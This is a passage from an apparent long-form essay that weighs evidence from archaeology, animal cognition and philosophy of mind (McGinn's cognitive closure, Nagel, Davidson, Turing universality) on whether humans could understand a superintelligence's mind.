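| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 |
| Last 50,000 | 27 |

The pace of innovation clearly picks up about 100,000 years ago, earlier than Klein's date, and the 50,000 years before his date have almost as many innovations as the 50,000 years after it. But 19 of the last 27 innovations fall between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, so the list does contain a burst where Klein saw one. Seven of those 19 are kinds of picture or carving that Colagè and d'Errico count separately by technique and subject, so a coarser list would show a smaller burst.

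Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, also found evidence for a burst. After they corrected the record for the loss of older objects to decay, the number of symbolic objects still peaked 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, with no gradual rise beforehand. They cautioned that much of the peak may come from where archaeologists have chosen to look.

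Even if symbolic objects did suddenly become common, that would not show that brains had changed. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined what living African foragers make and use. Much of it would leave no trace, because they move often and work in materials that rot. An archaeologist who applied Klein's reasoning to their abandoned camps might conclude that they had no symbolic thought. Similarly, the Tasmanians had a small toolkit, but nobody now supposes that their brains differed from their neighbours'. Klein is right to ask why early art is so rare, but a small, scattered population that painted mostly on skin and bark would also explain it.

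### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Both sides of this dispute argued about the last few hundred thousand years. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) went back to the first known stone tools to ask when people began to depend on cumulative culture. They needed a way to recognise a technique too complicated for one person to have invented.

Paige and Perreault compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. They counted the procedural units, or distinct steps, in each sequence. Knocking a sharp flake off a cobble takes very few steps, while the Levallois method takes more. In Levallois, the toolmaker trims the stone around its edge, shapes its upper surface into a low dome and prepares a spot to strike before removing a flake whose outline the earlier blows have fixed.

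Paige and Perreault's baseline came from tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by untrained people in experiments, and stones struck at random. These took one to six steps to make. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and ScienceAlert give the results for the ancient tools. Until 1.8 million years ago, tools took two to four steps, well within the baseline. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven, at or slightly above the top of the baseline. After that, they took five to eighteen. Paige and Perreault concluded that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the Neanderthal line and ours separated.

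"At least" matters here because the baseline is demanding. The untrained toolmakers were modern people who had grown up with tools and had much bigger brains than australopithecines. A technique that a modern beginner discovers in an afternoon might have taken australopithecines generations to work out. Knowledge could therefore have been accumulating long before it produced techniques beyond the ability of a modern novice.

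The earliest stone tools don't show whether their makers learned from one another. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap among dated African sites long enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make such tools. That would fit an unbroken tradition or repeated reinvention equally well. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) argues that individuals can learn the earliest methods of flaking stone without seeing anyone else do it.

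Colagè and d'Errico studied the same history through teaching. For each of 103 innovations, they estimated the simplest form of teaching that would keep it in use, then asked specialists to check their scores. Watching a cooperative expert is enough for the oldest tools. From about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago, many new techniques seem to require a teacher who explains while demonstrating. After about 75,000 years ago, more new techniques require learners to master separate modules and combine them later. The researchers found no abrupt change and argued that this rules out a single biological origin for modern cognition.

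That conclusion is too strong. Their scores measure how much teaching a technique requires, and people may have been able to explain things long before they had anything complicated to explain. A gradual rise in the scores could follow a sudden change in ability, just as school lessons get harder over several years even though pupils learn to read in one. But the study makes it difficult to find signs of a sudden change where Klein expected them.

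### What bees and chimpanzees can learn from each other

If the human break lay in cumulative culture, other animals should lack such culture. They do have traditions: chimpanzees in different forests use different tools, for example, and young ones learn by watching their elders. Many researchers held that animals learn in this way only what they could have worked out alone. Two experiments published in 2024 tested that claim.

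Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid and reach a drop of sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and none of them solved the puzzle. The experimenters then trained demonstrator bees by putting an extra reward behind the blue tab and later removing it. Of the 15 untrained bees paired with a demonstrator, 5 learned the whole sequence without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

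In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues report a similar test with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee could get peanuts from a machine by fetching a wooden ball, pulling a drawer open and holding it, putting the ball in and pushing the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and within another three months 14 others had learned from them.

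Like Paige and Perreault's test of stone tools, these experiments checked whether an animal can do something that untrained members of its species do not discover. The bees and chimpanzees could, but in both cases a human trainer had supplied the invention. The experiments show that these animals can learn a technique they would not discover on their own, but leave open whether a group of them would ever produce one by improving on what it inherited. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that researchers have so far found no such accumulated improvements in chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts.

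Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman replied to this sort of evidence in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). They accepted that other species accumulate changes and pass them on accurately, and that some do so without anything we would call culture. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new garden, so the crop can keep changing over generations. In their view, people differ in the range of what they can pass on. A bee's tradition can improve a little before reaching a limit, while people keep finding new kinds of things to improve.

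One proposed explanation for why human culture keeps growing is that people can represent one goal as part of another. Someone making breakfast has to fetch a bowl before pouring cereal, and may have to wash the bowl before fetching it. A creature that can nest goals deeply enough can build new techniques out of old ones. If other animals can handle only short sequences, their cultures will stop growing early even if they copy each other perfectly.

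"Open-ended" describes the difference better than "cumulative" did, because the bee evidence doesn't contradict it, but it is harder to test. Stone toolmaking gained barely three steps in well over a million years, so an observer 700,000 years ago might well have concluded that human culture had reached its limit too. An open-ended culture can also still have limits, just as the even numbers go on forever without including an odd one.

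### "Darwin's mistake"

Morgan and Feldman's explanation again locates the source of the difference in individual minds. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli had made the most ambitious case for a break there in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). Darwin wrote that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. Penn and his colleagues argued that he was wrong, and that a single difference underlies language, science, religion and much else.

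Penn and colleagues granted that animals notice relations they can perceive. A pigeon, for example, can learn that two shapes look alike. But they argued that animals cannot reinterpret such relations in terms of roles that anything could fill. A child who learns that an electron is to a nucleus roughly as a planet is to the sun has matched the electron with the planet because they play the same part in a larger pattern, although they look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues thought that the same ability lets us see weight as a hidden cause of many different events, or see that another person's behaviour depends on what she believes.

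Much of the argument concerned a laboratory task called relational matching. An animal sees a card with two circles and must choose between a card with two triangles and a card with a square and a cross. No shape on the first card appears on the others, so only sameness can guide the choice. Baboons and pigeons had passed versions of this task with 16 pictures on each card, but did much worse as the number fell. Penn and colleagues inferred that the animals were responding to how varied a display looked, which they could perceive without any idea of "same". They explained experiments on tools and on other minds in a similar way. A chimpanzee that avoids food when a dominant rival is facing it, for example, might know only that rivals who face food tend to take it.

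The journal published the paper with more than twenty replies. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton objected that it explained away good evidence from birds. In one of their experiments, scrub-jays hid food while another jay watched, and later had the chance to move it in private. Jays that had stolen food before moved it to new places, while jays with no such experience hardly did. The thieves appeared to be projecting their own habits onto the onlooker. Penn and colleagues thought a rule about hiding places and onlookers could explain the results equally well, but such a rule does not obviously explain why experience of stealing made a difference.

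José Luis Bermúdez asked whether the theory explains the human difference or only redescribes it. Saying that people reason about roles because they have a system for reasoning about roles doesn't explain where that system came from.

Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie proposed that much of the gap between humans and apes in relational matching comes from words. Chimpanzees that have learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" do far better at the task than others do. Their later study, *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (2014), found that children under four also fail the task, but that some kinds of practice with words help them pass. Part of the gap between adult humans and apes therefore comes from what adults have been taught. Teaching can't explain all of it, because three-year-olds soon learn the words by listening to people talk, whereas chimpanzees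 need long training to learn a few tokens.

Crows then passed the hard version of the task, in which each card shows only two shapes. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained two hooded crows to match cards that shared a colour, a shape or a number of items. When given two-shape cards that they could match only by relation, the birds chose correctly about three times in four without further training. Penn and colleagues had already argued that such success would not show that an animal grasps roles, because it could simply detect whether the shapes on a card varied, even when there were only two. They may be right, but then no animal's success on the task most often used to show a gap between human and animal minds could count as evidence against that gap.

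### Apes since 2025

Several recent experiments test apes for abilities that Penn and colleagues would attribute only to people. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye describe hiding treats under cups in front of three bonobos. A human partner, who would hand over any treat he found, sometimes saw where the treat was hidden and sometimes did not. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when he had not seen. They adjusted what they communicated to what he had seen, though a bonobo could perhaps learn to do this without any concept of ignorance.

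In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. Each chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes, chose a box, and then received a clue that pointed to the other one. If the first clue was weak, such as a rattle, and the second was strong, such as a glimpse of the food, the chimpanzees tended to switch. If the stronger clue came first, they tended to keep their first choice. In the most demanding test, they learned that an earlier clue was worthless, because a stone had made the rattle or the food they had glimpsed was a picture. They then gave that clue less weight. This looks like the beginning of an ability to treat evidence as evidence. A sceptic can reply that a chimpanzee doesn't need the concept of a reason to notice that a rattle stops predicting food once it knows about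 the stone.

The experiment on imagination had only one subject, Kanzi, a bonobo who had lived among people since infancy and could communicate by pointing at symbols. An experimenter sat opposite him with two empty cups and an empty jug. She pretended to pour juice into both cups, pretended to empty one, and asked him where the juice was. Amalia Bastos and Krupenye report in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (2026) that he chose the right cup 34 times out of 50. When one cup held real juice and the other only pretend juice, he usually took the real one, so he was not simply confusing the two. He kept track of something that was not there, but he was wrong about a third of the time on a game that many two-year-olds enjoy. His upbringing was also so unusual that his results may show more about what an ape can learn than about what apes ordinarily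 do.

None of this shows an ape reasoning about roles in the full sense Penn and colleagues meant. But apes now seem to have a little of the relevant ability in communication, evidence and pretence, which leaves fewer areas where Penn and colleagues could say they have none. This weakens the case for a difference in kind, which is most convincing when one side lacks the ability entirely.

### Two changes at different dates

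Whether there was a break depends on what one measures. The best candidate is the number of steps needed to make the most complicated stone tools. That number barely changed for well over two million years, and extending the trend from 700,000 years ago would not have predicted the eighteen steps reached later. Still, the rise took hundreds of thousands of years, and Paige and Perreault's ranges are too broad to show whether it began suddenly. There was also a real acceleration later, from about 100,000 years ago, but population size and connectedness explain it at least as well as a mutation does.

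There was no single moment at which an ape's brain became a human one. Simon Neubauer and colleagues showed in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) that after our species had brains as large as ours are now, their shape kept changing gradually and reached its present form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. How brains worked could also have changed late, so Klein may turn out to be partly right. But the finding doesn't support a leap in a single generation, such as Teilhard imagined.

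The change that looks most like a break is therefore in accumulated knowledge. But this change does not support step 2, the claim that animals cannot grasp our laws and ethics because of the break. If missing knowledge were the obstacle, an ape could overcome it by growing up among people who had the knowledge. Kanzi grew up this way, and he learned symbols, followed a good deal of spoken English and took part in pretend juice-pouring, but he did not progress from there to understanding contract law. The obstacle must lie in how an ape's mind develops, and there the evidence points to a difference that built up slowly.

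## Whether some ideas are closed to a kind of mind

If an ape can never understand contract law because of how its mind develops, there may be ideas that people can never understand for the same reason. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. He thought such closure prevents people from understanding how the brain produces consciousness.

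### McGinn's argument from other animals

McGinn defines a kind of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys presumably can't form the idea of an electron. Electrons exist anyway, so closure is a limit of the mind and doesn't imply that the property is unreal.

The definition is demanding, and the philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017) spelled out its three requirements in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. The obstacle has to lie in the mind itself, so our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because no other creature in our place could see past it either. It has to hold in principle, and not just because nobody has had the time or money to find out. It also has to be complete, so people aren't closed to an idea they can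 learn from a teacher, such as calculus.

McGinn argued by analogy that humans have limits of this kind. Minds evolved, just as bodies did, and each kind is suited to some tasks and not others. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't. Human minds evolved in the same way, so we should expect them to have limits too.

McGinn's argument from analogy can't prove its conclusion. In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioğlu (2016) compares it to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they are lit by the sun and some have moons. Reid's analogy gave people a reason to take the idea seriously, and Demircioğlu thinks McGinn's does too.

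McGinn also asked his readers to imagine somebody claiming that Cro-Magnons, who lived in Europe during the last Ice Age, could know everything. He expected this to sound absurd, but the example doesn't help him much if Cro-Magnons were born with abilities like ours. Boudry makes a similar point with a story in The Next Web's *Why philosophers believe we've reached peak human intelligence* (2019). Alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and find that the humans there can't see microbes or most kinds of light, and have no idea that space could be curved. The aliens report that most of the cosmos is beyond human understanding. They are wrong, because such people could learn about things they didn't yet know.

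The story shows how easily an observer can mistake missing knowledge for a missing ability. It doesn't show that we can understand every idea, since the aliens could have been right about something we still haven't discovered.

### Why evolution might leave gaps

McGinn took much of his picture from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides the things we don't understand into problems and mysteries. People could in principle solve a problem with the abilities they have, even if it took centuries, while a mystery lies outside those abilities. What counts as a mystery depends on the species, since armadillos can't do arithmetic and we can.

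Chomsky's work on language gave him a reason to expect mysteries. He argued that children can learn a language because they are born with a mental faculty suited to languages of a particular type. The same faculty would prevent them from learning other possible languages. He suggested that, more generally, whatever makes our minds good at some subjects might make them bad at others. In 1989 McGinn found this plausible and wondered whether our talent for physics prevented us from understanding consciousness.

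McGinn later changed his mind. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he doubts that being good at knowing one thing should make anyone bad at knowing another. Some animals, for example, can see both in front of them and behind them. He now prefers an explanation based on energy: brains use a lot of it, and natural selection doesn't favor abilities that use energy without benefiting the animal. David Wolpert (2022) makes the same argument in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* He writes that the brain uses more energy per gram than any organ except the heart and liver, so we should expect to have little more intelligence than our ancestors needed on the savanna.

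Because brains need so many resources, we have good reason to expect limits on what we can understand, but we can't tell much from this about where those limits are. Our ancestors had no use for quantum mechanics, yet we developed it. McGinn replies that such knowledge is a by-product of abilities that were useful. He is probably right, but then his argument can't be used to identify the ideas we can't grasp, because any given idea might be another by-product.

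Wolpert adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. No other species has ever been able to understand all of reality. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n cases without an exception, the chance that the next will be one is 1 in n + 2. With a billion species, the chance that we are the exception is about one in a billion.

But no other species has done long division, so the same calculation would give odds of a billion to one against our being able to do it. Laplace's rule works only if we have no reason to think the next case differs from the others, and the dispute is about whether people differ from other animals in the relevant way.

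### What animals cannot ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people's ability to ask questions undermined the analogy between their limits and those of other animals, as Boudry reports in The Next Web. A dog can't find out whether there is a largest prime number because it can't even ask the question. People can ask it, notice if they have put it badly, and try a better version.

Demircioğlu quotes a related argument by Dennett about the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett suggested that if we can understand all such sentences, we could understand the book.

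Perhaps we couldn't understand such a book even if we could read every sentence, because a reader can follow each line of a long proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. The best short book on a subject may also be a poor one. The library also contains the best ten-word explanation of general relativity, which would explain very little. Dennett relies on something close to the universality claim, that a mind with general language and reasoning can understand whatever can be understood, and his library doesn't establish that claim.

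In 2003, Uriah Kriegel argued more strictly that to understand a question we must know what would count as an answer. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out his argument step by step. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" needn't know John's weight, but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel concluded that nobody can fully understand a problem without some conception of a possible solution. Rats have no conception of trigonometry, so trigonometric problems never trouble them. The problem of consciousness does trouble us, so Kriegel thought McGinn couldn't coherently hold that we understand it but are closed to every possible solution.

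Demircioğlu answered that closure need not involve questions. Bevandić reports his argument that a colour-blind animal's trouble with red is not a failure to understand questions about it. Other animals detect smells without asking anything. Demircioğlu calls a limit like colour-blindness non-linguistic closure. In linguistic closure, an animal can't grasp something because it can't understand a question about it. If animals have non-linguistic limits, people may have them too, and our ability to ask questions would not get us past them.

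This defends the analogy's logic, but the examples are about the senses. A colour-blind person can't see red but can learn which wavelengths of light look red to others, measure them with an instrument and understand why ripe tomatoes reflect them. To show that an idea could be closed to us in this way, we would want an animal that lacks an idea for some reason other than lacking language. Such animals may well exist, but they are hard to identify because every animal that lacks the idea of an electron also lacks language.

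In his reply to Kriegel, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioğlu also rejected the idea that anyone who can understand a question can understand its answer. Bevandić gives one of Demircioğlu's examples, in which a child asks where something is. The child understands the question, but understanding some of the possible answers would require the theory of relativity.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by understanding a question. Demircioğlu grants that people can understand questions about any property, because understanding a question takes so little. Anybody who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call space-time?" has asked a question about space-time. But if asking is that easy, it doesn't assure us that we could follow the answer. Kriegel requires more, and by his standard it is not obvious that we understand every question we can put into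 words. McGinn remarked that the problem of consciousness is hard to state clearly. Dennett's reply shows that, unlike dogs, we can investigate our own ignorance, but it doesn't show that every investigation could succeed.

### A theory that nobody can picture

Besides arguing from animals, McGinn tried to show that people are closed to a particular property, whatever it is about the brain that explains why it is conscious. He was sure that there is such a property because he ruled out miracles. We might look for it through introspection (attending to our own experience) or by studying the brain. We find pains and colours through introspection, but nothing about how they depend on brain cells. When we study the brain, we find cells and chemicals arranged in space, and McGinn argued that theories built to explain those observations would only ever bring in more things of the same physical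 sort. He concluded that neither method could give us the concept we need.

If McGinn was right, closure has little to do with intelligence. He wrote that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A superintelligence could therefore share our blind spots, while a mind no cleverer than ours might find the answer easy if it formed its concepts in some other way. This fits badly with the argument from animals, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale.

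Vlerick and Boudry objected that his argument confuses two kinds of understanding, having a true and connected account of something and having an intuitive grasp of that account, so that it seems to make sense. Astronomers once had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the Earth, but the system was false. In quantum mechanics, physicists may have a true account without an intuitive grasp of it. According to the theory, a particle can be in a superposition, which people often describe as being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture that, but physicists can still write down the equation, calculate what the particle will do and test the result.

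Vlerick and Boudry distinguish psychological closure, the inability to picture a true theory, from representational closure, the inability to produce one at all. They argue that McGinn needed to establish representational closure, but that his talk of spinning heads and bizarre theories is evidence only of psychological closure. They concede that their objection doesn't rule out that some ideas are closed to us.

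The criticism fits the later book they quote these phrases from better than the 1989 paper. In that paper, McGinn did argue that we could never form the necessary concept. But the distinction is a problem for that argument too. He allowed that our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. If so, people already have a third way of forming concepts, and he would need to explain why it couldn't help with the brain.

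However, a correct answer isn't always a theory. In The Next Web, Boudry recalls the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. Nobody in the story can do anything with that number, whereas physicists can apply the equations of quantum mechanics to new cases and find mistakes in one another's work. That seems to count as conceptual access, even without a mental picture of what the equations describe.

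The same approach helps less with values. Someone might accurately describe what a strange mind would choose in every situation and still not see why anyone would want those things.

Boudry also doubts that a limit would have to be absolute. Each new idea might take more effort than the last, so that progress slows but never becomes impossible. Such ideas would not be closed in McGinn's sense, but people might still never learn them.

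### People who never develop beyond nine

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that it makes sense to talk about things we could never conceive of. He was answering the objection that we would have no idea what we were talking about. He imagined a species whose members never develop beyond a mental age of nine. We could translate their language, and they know a good deal about the world, but we could truly say that they will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism.

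If people like us had never existed, electricity would still work as it does now, and the equations would still be beyond the nine-year-olds, though nobody would be there to notice. Nagel then imagined that one of them takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are things his kind could never understand. He can't give an example, but the idea that such things exist makes sense and is true. Nagel believed we are probably in the same position.

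The nine-year-old can think that something or other is beyond him because the thought is general. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, uses the tallest man in the world as an example. Someone who has never met this man, and knows nothing else about him, can still believe on general grounds that the tallest man is over eight feet tall. Believing it of a particular person takes more than that. Similarly, the nine-year-old would need the missing concepts only if he tried to say what was beyond him.

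Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, had attacked the idea of wholly alien ways of thinking in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts for organising experience. Davidson proposed identifying schemes with languages, so that two languages share a scheme if each can be translated into the other. Speakers with a completely different scheme would then have a language we could not translate at all. Davidson asked how we could ever tell that they were speaking.

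We find out that noises are speech by working out what some of them mean. To do that, we have to assume that the speakers mostly believe what we would believe in their place, for example that it is raining when they are getting wet. If we couldn't interpret any of the noises, we would have no grounds for calling them a language, and so none for saying that they expressed a conceptual scheme.

Davidson considered a way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson replied that we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. That seems too quick, because if the Saturnian kept asking Plutonians for tools and coming back with the right ones, we would have decent evidence that he understood them.

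Nagel's example avoids most of Davidson's argument, because the nine-year-olds could translate much of what we say. They would understand us when we asked for soup or complained about the cold, so they would have good reason to think we were still talking when we discussed Maxwell's equations.

Davidson also had an argument about partial failures of translation. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl (both are boats with two masts), he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word differently from us. Davidson thought that nothing settles in general whether such a mismatch is a difference of belief or of concepts. That is plausible for boats, but much less plausible for someone who still can't follow Maxwell's equations after years of lessons, because he has no rival opinion about them.

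Nagel's thought experiment shows that some ideas could be closed to us, and that we could correctly believe that some are without being able to name one. It doesn't show that any ideas are in fact closed to us. Davidson's argument shows that once we have good evidence that a mind has an outlook, we probably understand part of it already. A being might have an outlook we couldn't translate at all, but we might never notice. So if we could make sense of a conversation with a superintelligence, its outlook would not be wholly closed to us, though large parts of it might be.

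### Whether mathematics has the limits of language

The quantum example suggests that mathematics can let people reason about things they cannot picture. But Wolpert argues that mathematics may itself be narrowly limited. Every proof is a finite series of statements, and each statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as the five-symbol string "1 + 1 = 2". Human language has the same form, and Wolpert thinks mathematics inherited it from language. People developed language for purposes such as boasting round the campfire after a hunt, so it would be remarkable luck if its form could also express the whole of reality.

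Wolpert compares us to ants that describe their world in trails of scent. The trails might capture everything that ants can detect, and an ant might conclude that scent is wonderfully suited to describing the universe. He also considers the paramecium, a single-celled creature that can't answer questions and doesn't know that questions exist. He wonders whether there is something just as basic as asking questions that we can't imagine but would need in order to understand reality.

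Wolpert separates this worry from the limits that mathematicians have already proved. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms and rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can state that limit and explain what is missing, but Wolpert is interested in things that we couldn't even describe as missing.

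The weakest step in Wolpert's argument is inferring what mathematics can be about from the form it takes. A finite string can describe something infinite. "The set of all whole numbers" is six words long. Logicians have studied languages with infinitely long sentences, and Wolpert concedes that they define and discuss these languages in ordinary finite ones. He replies that such definitions only refer to things we can't directly hold in our minds. But by that standard, nobody can conceive of the whole numbers either, since nobody has held all of them in mind. If referring to the whole numbers is enough for us to conceive of them, Wolpert needs to explain why it wouldn't be enough for the rest of reality.

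Mathematicians can prove a limit close to the one that worries him. There are only as many possible computer programs as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. So for most real numbers, no program could print the digits. But people understand this limit too, and it isn't clear that explaining anything in the world requires one of those numbers.

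Wolpert recognizes that his own essay consists of finite strings and might be missing something for that reason. He ends by suggesting that people may create more capable minds within 50 to 100 years and could then ask them whether there are things we can't conceive of. If they answered yes, we would understand the answer and believe it on their authority, which would put us in the position of Nagel's nine-year-old but with better evidence.

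### Why experience is a separate matter

McGinn also relied on a kind of closure that many people find obvious. A man born blind can't form a concept of what it is like to see red, and people can't conceive of what bats experience when they find their way by echoes. He held more generally that nobody can form a concept of a type of experience without having had it.

The bat comes from Nagel's earlier paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats are mammals, so Nagel assumed that they have experiences, but they perceive much of the world by shrieking and detecting the echoes. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel pointed out that this would only tell him what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Dennett denied that facts about the bat's experience are closed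 to us in principle.

Bats are not more capable than we are, so even if Nagel was right, this barrier comes from a difference in senses and bodies rather than in capability. The barrier between the dog and its owner at the vet's doesn't depend on capability either. Nagel noted that intelligent bats or Martians might be equally unable to conceive what it is like to be human. He thought there was a similar barrier between himself and a person deaf and blind from birth, though neither need be cleverer than the other.

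The barrier also comes in degrees. Nagel mentioned that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. He thought that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine, very roughly, what a bat's sonar is like. Such a person's advantage over the rest of us would be a sense more like the bat's, not greater intelligence.

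A superintelligence might have experiences that we could never imagine, or it might have none. Neither possibility would settle whether we could understand its aims. For example, we know that a bat chases a moth to eat it, even though we may never know what it is like to perceive a moth by sonar.

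## Whether language and general reasoning remove the barrier

According to the universality claim, a mind with general language and reasoning can, given time and aids, understand whatever can be understood. This contradicts McGinn's view that evolution left people permanently unable to understand some ideas. If the claim is true, only one threshold matters for understanding, and people have already crossed it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated".

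### Hanson's reply to Vinge

In the 1998 debate he organised about Vinge, Hanson responded to Vinge's comparison of us to goldfish by asking whether understanding depends on which mind is more intelligent. He thought a mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. A goldfish can't think abstractly and presumably doesn't understand other goldfish either, so its failure to understand us has little to do with our being cleverer.

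Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones. Road signs, for example, can convey only the messages somebody designed them for, while English speakers constantly say things nobody has said before. Hanson suggested that our ancestors acquired a general language perhaps because they had to keep track of who said what about whom in large tribes. He saw little reason to think that people with such a language could not follow a new concept of mind once somebody explained it, or develop it themselves. He noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

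Hanson's reply is more modest than it sounds, because he was talking about understanding the general nature of another mind. Somebody can know how courts work without knowing why a judge decided a particular case as she did. Hanson also set a low standard for understanding, writing that some really stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. A programmer in 1998 could have entered facts about vaccines in a form that let a program conclude that a vaccinated child was protected. If that counts as understanding immunity, people will easily understand a superintelligence in the same sense, but that understanding may not be very useful to them.

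A few weeks earlier, Hanson had written in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that "given enough of us and enough time" people could understand "just about anything important". He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had seduced him. He argued that superintelligences would be incomprehensible only if the sciences of mind had missed all the important concepts. Older researchers in those sciences, he said, complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This could mean that researchers have already found most of the concepts there are, but it would also happen if human minds could form only those concepts. Hanson recognised that his opponents would have to give the second explanation.

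### A clerk who can run any program

Damien Sullivan had a more exact reason for thinking there is only one threshold. It comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that calculates by following fixed rules, as a clerk might.

The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. It looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a limited number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A simple machine of this kind adds one to a number written in binary, which uses only 0s and 1s. It starts at the right-hand end. Whenever it finds a 1, it changes the 1 to a 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011, which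 is eleven, it produces 1100, which is twelve.

That machine can only add one. But Turing realised that the table of rules can itself be written on the tape, in code. He designed a machine, now called a universal Turing machine, that reads any such table and follows its rules step by step. It can add one or play chess, depending on which rules are on the tape. Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that it couldn't do with enough tape and time, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one.

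If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle work through every step of its thinking. As Sullivan (1998) wrote in *Re: The Singularity*, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He was answering someone who thought it presumptuous to assume that nothing could surpass us as far as we surpass other animals. Sullivan thought this no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will be able to compute things that existing ones can't. In his view, a bigger or faster mind differs from ours as a new computer differs from an old one, and not in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

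The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed amount of memory, such as a turnstile, which only needs to store whether somebody has paid. Turing machines can do things that no finite automaton can. He argues that there is no similar jump beyond Turing machines, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though perhaps slowly. Aaronson concludes that if future minds merely think ten thousand times faster than we do, we could still follow their history in "extreme slow motion".

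Strictly speaking, a person without paper is not a universal computer, because a brain has limited memory. One commenter made this point in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, and another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That's true, since we can buy more notebooks. But then the universal computer is the person together with the notebooks, and the person might not understand what is in them.

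### A child who can calculate anything

Another commenter in that discussion described what this could be like for a child in kindergarten. Boolean logic consists of rules for combining 0s and 1s, such as "write 0 if both are 1, and otherwise write 1". Applying that rule alone enough times is sufficient for any calculation that a digital computer does. A young child could learn the rule and, in principle, use it to calculate how electrons behave in a semiconductor. But the child wouldn't know what the symbols were for or how they related to anything else. If the child forgot part of the procedure, they couldn't work it out again and might not notice that something was missing.

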